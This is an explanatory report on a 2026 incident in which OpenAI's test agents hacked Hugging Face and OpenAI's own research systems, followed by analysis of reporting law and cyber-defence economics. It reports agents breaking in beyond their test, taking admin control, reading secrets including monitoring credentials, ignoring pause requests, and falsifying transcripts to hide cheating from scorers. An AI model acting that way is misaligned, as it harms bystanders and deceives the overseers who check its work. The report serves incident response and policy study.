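A week later the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. Responders found unauthorised accounts, took the service offline and preserved its storage. They rebuilt it with tighter controls, but the agents were back on the internet within two days. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident didn't realise that the agents had been communicating with each other. The June responders and the team in May had seen this, but the information didn't reach the people deciding whether testing could resume.

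The alert that finally led to a full response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, nearly six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. It concerned a further attack, this time on OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a group of servers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

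OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face logins in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after its own systems were breached, and its records contained OpenAI's server name. Making this match required evidence from both companies.

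### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Many came from logs on the application at Modal, which the company retrieved while stopping the attack, according to its timeline as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wiping that machine without first retrieving the logs might have destroyed most of this record.

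Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an exploit from launching one. Anthropic classes incident response as benign use, but this kind involves the same material its classifiers are designed to detect.

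Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran a compressed version on its own computers. It helped the team rebuild the timeline and work out how the agents had disguised their data. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and decoding the data revealed the rest. Hugging Face could then replace credentials it would otherwise have missed. It says the analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

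Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an emergency. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. A small hospital may lack the hardware or staff to run a large model, so for many victims it is more realistic to get approval for a hosted model in advance, or to contract with a response firm that already has approval. OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access only after the incident.

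Records of an attacking agent's activity also need protection. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, usually to hide cheating from the automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Investigators still have good reason to keep a second record that the agent can't write to, such as the network's traffic logs.

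### Recovery, and what OpenAI changed

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced logins even for systems the agents hadn't directly entered. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and took Artifactory out of the affected research environment. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of internal models, but it found another version still in light use and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI needed more than a week to find every copy in use, even though it owned the models and had full control of the computers.

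OpenAI's training pause was partial. On 25 July it stopped training and running the internal research model and the models derived from it. Separately, it delayed reinforcement learning for its frontier models. It still released Astra to selected organisations in September.

OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alerts. It now monitors its models' written reasoning during far more of its training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

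According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they may do worse on a new kind of misbehaviour. The new default of pausing when uncertain seems more important than the monitoring. On 27 June an alert reached people, but they let the test continue because nothing required them to stop.

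### Reporting duties and deadlines

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, though the FBI declined to comment to Fortune. California, US federal and EU laws set different reporting deadlines.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Would it cover this case? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Uncertain |
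| US critical infrastructure reporting law (CIRCIA) | Victims in critical sectors, once the final rule is in force | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Depends on whether the victim falls under the rule |
| US securities rules | Companies listed on a stock exchange | Four business days after judging an incident material | Not for a privately held victim such as Hugging Face |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cyber breach under the voluntary code of practice | Disputed |
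| EU NIS2 directive | Cloud companies and other listed services | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, a month for a final report | Possibly, for Hugging Face |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations holding personal data | 72 hours | Only if the breach put people's data at risk |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law in the table that most directly concerns a developer's own models. It covers loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' falsified transcripts might qualify, since ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that the risk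 fell well short of a catastrophe, which under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Even if the law applied, its deadline would have been too late to help Hugging Face. If the duty to report began on 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory, a report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. The EU code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, one day before the break-in began, but that report would have gone to regulators, who would have had to guess that Hugging Face was in danger.

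The federal rules in the table are written mainly for organisations that suffer an attack. They don't specifically require an AI company to report that its agents have attacked someone else. The AI Act places a duty on developers, but OpenAI never put the internal model on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Commission also couldn't enforce the Act's rules for these models until 2 August, after the incident.

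The EU's Cyber Resilience Act would help with part of the problem. Since 11 September 2026, it has required software makers to report a flaw in their product within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. In this case, JFrog would report the flaw after hearing from OpenAI. However, the duty applies to exploitation by a "malicious actor", and a test agent without a malicious user may not be one.

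### Investigations and California's lawsuit

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they needed because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many to read by hand. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they say the company withheld nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its repairs. The account of missed alerts therefore comes from OpenAI, which says the security firm CrowdStrike, one of its advisers, helped to validate key findings.

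According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to have much more access, so that they can run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. This would help explain why the agents attacked, which matters to any developer training similar models.

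California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry. CBS News said the agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, Reuters wrote on the 4th, citing Bloomberg.

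Schneier, a security expert, asks why OpenAI doesn't face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case with the Morris worm. Robert Morris was convicted because he meant his program to enter other people's computers, even though he didn't mean to do damage. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended that kind of entry, which makes a criminal case much harder. A civil claim about inadequate safeguards doesn't face quite the same obstacle.

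### An agent running in many places

The agents attacking Hugging Face had no servers of their own. They passed commands through ordinary public websites and more than a hundred disposable addresses, and when a defence blocked one route they tried another. But the models all ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have ended the attack at any time by stopping the test. If a criminal group ran copies of an open-weight model on rented and hijacked machines in ten countries, nobody could shut them all down in this way.

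Responders could still interrupt the group's agents in several ways, each with side effects.

- **Suspend the machines.** Cloud companies can do this quickly for the accounts they identify. A hijacked account belongs to another victim, whose website or hospital system may stop along with the agent.
- **Cut the lines of communication.** Companies and courts can block the sites through which the agents exchange commands. In 2014 Microsoft took control of 23 internet domains belonging to No-IP, an address service that criminals were using, and disrupted service for many legitimate customers as well. Agents using popular websites would create the same problem on a larger scale.
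- **Replace stolen logins.** This removes the agents' access without touching anybody else's machine, but legitimate programs stop working until their owners update them.
- **Clean infected machines remotely.** In 2021 the FBI obtained a court's permission to remove attackers' access tools from hundreds of American computers without first asking the owners. It didn't repair the flaw that had let the attackers in. A mistake in such an operation could damage a bystander's system, and an American warrant gives no authority over a computer in Brazil.
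- **Mislead the agents.** OpenAI's agents give some support to the March 2026 report's idea of feeding an attacking agent disruptive text, because they often trusted each other's messages and at one point waited when another agent asked them to hold. But some ignored requests to pause, and a false message could also set off something worse than the attack.

If responders act in one country first, the AI agent's remaining copies can move or change their logins, but waiting until everyone is ready lets the attack continue. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries jointly took over the infrastructure of Emotet, a large network of hijacked computers, but Emotet was active again by November. An agent that can write new tools might recover faster, though it would still need computers and working logins.

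States have the legal power to coordinate such operations, but private companies often have the people and the data. A US memorandum of August 2026 deals with authorised private operations against foreign criminal groups. Without authorisation, a company that breaks into an attacker's server risks prosecution under the same law that Schneier wants applied to OpenAI. Authorisation could remove that risk in the United States, but it can't make the break-in legal in the country where the server is located, which may see it as an American attack.

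The Hugging Face case shows how easily such an operation could hit the wrong target. On 13 July, Hugging Face knew only that a fast and skilful attacker was working from a server at Modal. A company looking for a foreign gang could have taken this as evidence of one, but the agents belonged to an American AI company and the server belonged to a bystander. Hugging Face was able to have the application shut down with Modal's cooperation without knowing who was behind the attack. An operation against the attacker's own systems should require much stronger proof of the attacker's identity, which in this case arrived a week after the attack had ended.

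## How the scale of the defences compares with the threat

A response team helps only the organisations that have one, and most other defences depend on someone joining a programme, installing a patch or reading an alert. How much these defences protect a whole country depends on how many organisations they reach and how soon.

### Participants, money and the price of a test

Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports that about 150 organisations joined the project's first 50 or so in June 2026. OpenAI's programme is larger, with 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces" by September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). One organisation may have several workspaces, so the number of organisations could be lower.

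The United States alone has roughly 50,000 community water systems and 90,000 local governments. If all 2,000 Daybreak members were water utilities, they would make up only 4% of the country's water systems, and many members are security companies, defence organisations and police forces. Counting organisations understates the reach of the largest ones. The utilities at one OpenAI meeting in September together served more than half of the US population, although attending the meeting did not in itself fix any vulnerabilities.

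Eligibility is growing much faster than membership. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement that lets every verified American government body, including local and tribal ones, buy Daybreak Blue at half price until the end of 2028. Blue is the lower tier and keeps GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards in place.

OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help, and wants defenders to use it within six months. If all of it were divided equally among the 50,000 water systems, each would get $20,000. At $168 a run, that would pay for about 120 runs like the ones that took GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy, which is far more testing than a small utility could act on. The same money would employ an American security engineer for perhaps two months, so it is a small budget for repairs.

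Public funding is not obviously larger than OpenAI's $1 billion. The main US grant programme for state and local cybersecurity, created in 2021, offered $1 billion over four years. CISA, the federal agency that helps such defenders, lost about a third of its staff in 2025, according to Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*. A fair comparison would set these sums against the cost of securing the services, including new equipment and years of salaries, but OpenAI's announcement does not estimate that cost. For scale, Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a forecast of $213 billion in worldwide security spending for 2025. OpenAI's $1 billion is less than 1% of six months' spending at that rate.

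A single automated attack and a single defensive test should cost about the same, because a tester can run the same model against the same network, but defenders need more runs. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI across everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate it on one part. At $168 a run, a council with 20 separate networks would pay $3,360 to test each one once, or about $40,000 a year to test them all monthly, while an attacker can pay for just one run against one network.

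Defenders can also save money. They can give the tester source code and a map of the network, and one test by a software maker can protect all its customers. But the price of a run doesn't include the work of checking and fixing whatever the test finds. Without knowing what that work costs, nobody can say how much cheaper it is to attack a typical hospital than to defend it.

### How many systems are still exposed when attackers catch up

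A simple calculation shows how much defenders could repair before attackers can download a model as good as the restricted one.

Suppose that an open-weight model matches the restricted one after *L* days. Defenders need *f* days to find a flaw and *r* days to write the patch, and from then on half of the remaining systems install it every *h* days. If *L* is at least *f* + *r*, the share of systems still exposed is:

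2^(−(*L* − *f* − *r*)/*h*)

If *L* is shorter than that, every system is still exposed. The table assumes 30 days each for finding and patching. It uses two values of *h*: 55 days, from Verizon's 2024 report, and 43 days, the newest figure, which CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* attributes to Verizon's 2026 report.

| Lag of the open-weight model | Still exposed, *h* = 55 | Still exposed, *h* = 43 |
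| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 69% | 62% |
| 120 days | 47% | 38% |
| 180 days | 22% | 14% |
| 210 days | 15% | 9% |

The last three rows fall within the measured lag of roughly four to seven months. At a lag of 120 days, halving the installation time from 43 days to 21.5 cuts the exposed share from 38% to 14%. Delaying attackers by another two months would reduce it by the same amount, but a defender has more control over its own installation time.

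Organisations did not get faster at fixing flaws, although the second column seems to show that they did. Its two values measure different things, and the figure comparable to 43 days was 32 days a year earlier. The 43-day median is also not a true half-life. The organisations that Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, so the median apparently describes mainly the repairs they finished.

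*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) draws on better data, more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. In 2025, 35% of the vulnerable instances (one flaw on one machine, for example) were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. If repairs had continued at that pace, about 1% would have been open after 120 days. Instead the share levelled off at 9%, or roughly 47 million instances that nobody seems likely to fix soon. The formula therefore underestimates both how many instances are fixed in the first month and how many stay open long afterwards. Those left open matter most to an attacker who scans the whole internet.

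It also counts systems, while an intruder may need only one unpatched system to get into an organisation. If each of ten machines independently has a 9% chance of being unpatched, the chance that at least one is unpatched is 61% (1 − 0.91¹⁰). Unpatched machines tend to cluster in badly run networks, so the real figure is probably lower for most organisations and close to 100% for some.

The assumed 30 days for a patch is optimistic for difficult flaws, since PHP's developers needed ten weeks to patch theirs. With *r* at 70 days and a lag of 120, the exposed share rises from 38% to 72%. The formula also holds *h* constant, although every additional patch takes time from the same staff. Abbasi reports that organisations' median repair time, counted from detection, held steady at nine days in 2025. They closed more flaws than ever, but over four years the number of instances had grown from 68.7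 million to 527.3 million, and the backlog at day 28 from 31 million to 184 million. Abbasi recommends automated repair, which Qualys has a commercial interest in promoting, but the growth in the workload is hard to dispute.

Several other omissions pull in different directions:

- Attackers can study a patch as soon as it appears, so they may not need to wait for the better model.
- Some attackers get the restricted model early through a stolen account.
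- Attackers also need time to find the flaw once they have the model, which gives defenders longer than the formula allows.
- Defenders never find some flaws, and a default password isn't a software flaw at all.

The percentages are therefore useful mainly for comparing policies, not for forecasting how many organisations attackers will break into. They suggest that a three-month head start achieves rather little if patching continues at today's speed.

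### Defenders the programmes miss

Operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the money, staff and time for security, as Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out. OpenAI's subsidy scheme gives priority to organisations such as water and electricity companies, local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI does not include hospitals in these examples, but it mentions health systems elsewhere in the announcement and invites applications from critical infrastructure operators generally.

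A utility also needs somebody to show its staff how to use the model. OpenAI is starting a pilot for this with MS-ISAC, an American organisation that shares threat information among thousands of public bodies, including utilities, public hospitals and schools. The pilot covers an initial group of defenders in the public sector and the water sector. It is probably the most useful part of the programme for a small utility, but also much harder to expand than a discount.

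Old industrial equipment is a problem even for operators with access. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo calls the pace of repair "glacial" in Alger (2026), *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI's Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense*. Operators have to schedule downtime and coordinate devices, and a device that doesn't come back on can be enormously expensive. They also depend on manufacturers for updates. In 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, owners of industrial controllers had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its software. Murphy and Stone note that this took weeks, and never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business. The owner's best remaining option for such a device is usually to isolate it from the network or replace it.

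Ordinary small firms get little direct help and depend on their suppliers' updates, which many are slow to install. A British government survey cited by Murphy and Stone found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor sign-in, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Businesses can fix all of these weaknesses without a frontier model.

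Volunteer software projects have a different shortage, which is time to read reports of flaws. More access to flaw-finding models can add to the reports waiting for review. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* lists curl's bug bounty and the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software, among the programmes that closed under their backlogs. Credits for using models help a maintainer only if they also reduce the work of reading reports.

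Access also largely follows alliances. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than fifteen countries, and the Financial Times, as cited by Techzine, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had joined. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. That is 3,000 times the 100 million tokens assumed earlier for one attack.

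Defenders in countries outside these arrangements still benefit when an American company fixes software they use, but they get no help with locally written systems or with settings that only they can change. They can download open-weight models, but attackers get those models at the same time, so these defenders lack the head start that early access gives others.

### Why cheap attacks endanger small victims

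Many poorly defended organisations have escaped serious attacks so far. Murphy and Stone's explanation is that there were more vulnerable organisations than skilled criminals to attack them, so criminals chose the victims that paid best. Spending little on security could therefore be a reasonable risk for a small company.

AI weakens that bet by lowering the smallest ransom worth pursuing. CyberScoop reports that 69% of ransomware victims said they hadn't paid. If the other 31% pay, and the labour behind a successful break-in costs $5,000 (an illustrative figure), criminals need about $16,000 from each victim who pays to break even. If a successful break-in costs $42, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's newer ranges, they need only about $135.

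The real minimum is higher, because nobody was defending those ranges and criminals still have to negotiate, launder the money and avoid arrest. But even if it were ten times the estimate, a small dental practice would still be worth attacking.

Murphy and Stone add that people without technical training can now attempt attacks and may be harder to identify. Police have relied on attackers' habits, such as reusing tools and working regular hours, which an agent needn't share. The traces that Pasquini and colleagues found identify an agent's model and scaffolding, but not the person who started it.

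An attack can also do great harm while earning the attackers very little. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 cost its victims more than $4 billion, yet only about $250,000 reached the attackers' Bitcoin address. Investigators attributed it to North Korea, but its purpose remains unclear, so the low earnings may not mean it failed. Microsoft had released the necessary patch two months before the attack.

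An organisation with neglected security often doesn't suffer all the harm from an attack. Customers lose their data and patients wait for treatment, so managers may still find it in their own interest to do nothing. Murphy and Stone expect many organisations to invest in security only after serious damage. If a wave of attacks then makes thousands of them hire at once, there may not be enough security staff for them all.

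The argument dates from August 2025, and the NCSC's November 2026 account fits it well. However, the argument lacks a count of victims by size. A rise in attacks on small organisations relative to large ones would be much stronger evidence for it than a rise in attacks overall.

### Whether AI favours defenders in the long run

The opposing case is that defenders can eventually find nearly all the flaws. Murphy and Stone draw their main argument for it from a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe. When both sides search very little, they tend to find different flaws, so extra searching by both mostly helps the attacker. But once both search thoroughly, the defender has already found most of the flaws the attacker finds.

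In a simplified model, a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share *x* of them. The defender patches every flaw it finds, and a given organisation installs a share *q* of those patches in time. The attacker then has 100*x*(1 − *qx*) usable flaws against that organisation.

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws, all patches installed | 91% installed | 50% installed |
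| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 27 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 16 | 50 |
| 100% | 0 | 9 | 50 |

If an organisation installs every patch, better AI on both sides first makes its security worse and then much better. An organisation that installs half or fewer of its patches never gets the later improvement, because each advance in the search for flaws helps the attacker more than it hinders them. Real software also changes, and new code brings new flaws. Still, the central point of the dispute is probably that AI could favour well-run defenders and harm badly run ones at the same time.

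The National Academies expect attackers to gain first, because finding a flaw and writing an exploit are easy to compress into fewer steps, while defenders have to coordinate repairs across teams and complex systems. They think defenders could later check, patch and monitor their systems continuously. This advantage may last, because attackers can't easily match defenders' view of their own networks. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also argues that attackers will have short-term opportunities and defenders a long-term advantage.

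Murphy and Stone largely agree about the distant future. They expect AI review to reduce flaws per line of new code, and defenders to win eventually at spotting intruders. But they object that most code in use is already written, and that each company has to fit new monitoring tools into its own unusual systems. Withers is less confident that defenders will come out ahead, partly because attackers can tolerate unreliable AI and collateral damage better than defenders such as hospitals can. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine proposed arguments for each side, so the number of arguments doesn't show which side will have the advantage.

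If defenders are gaining, the number of machines that stay unpatched for a long time should fall even as researchers report more flaws. In Qualys's records, that number grew in 2025. But most of that year came before the strongest models and the programmes built around them, so the 2026 figures will be a better test.

### The August 2026 open letter

In late August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months and called for a worldwide surge in defence. A week later, OpenAI said more than 150 organisations supported the letter.

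| Group | What the letter calls for | Sum, date or target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every organisation | Treat defence as urgent; fix the worst weaknesses; protect what can't be patched in other ways | None |
| Security and technology companies | Test against frontier models; help infrastructure operators install tools and verify fixes | None |
| Governments | Fund essential services; share intelligence; widen trusted access; impose costs on attackers | None |
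| Frontier AI companies | Provide access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support | None |

The advice is sound. The signatories recommend using cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems, which partly answers Withers's concern about cost. They also propose sensible measures of progress: how many organisations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. But they set no starting figures and name nobody to collect the results, so a company could sign and change nothing without outsiders being able to show that it had broken its word.

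Gallagher objects that infrastructure teams can't improve much in a few months without concrete plans and a budget. Chris Hughes of Noma Security points out that many signatories sell cloud services, AI or security products and would profit from higher spending. Both critics also work for security vendors, though that doesn't make them wrong about the missing budget. Hughes also thinks appeals won't change companies' priorities without market and regulatory incentives. This is the more serious criticism, because neglected organisations pass their losses on to others. The signatories don't ask governments for minimum security standards or for liability when neglect harms customers.

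The defences also require little that would slow AI developers down. A month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the letter called for continuous monitoring and traceable agents, but not for delaying a dangerous model or withholding its weights. Its signatories say the worldwide spread of cyber capability "can be a net positive".

OpenAI's programme, which followed on 3 September, had a sum of $1 billion, a six-month target and a list of priorities, all of which the letter lacked. This is a real commitment by one signatory, and others had already made smaller ones, such as Anthropic's credits for open-source security. None of this money depends on the letter. The signatories could still make the letter useful by publishing each quarter how many under-resourced organisations they had helped and how many serious flaws those organisations had fixed.
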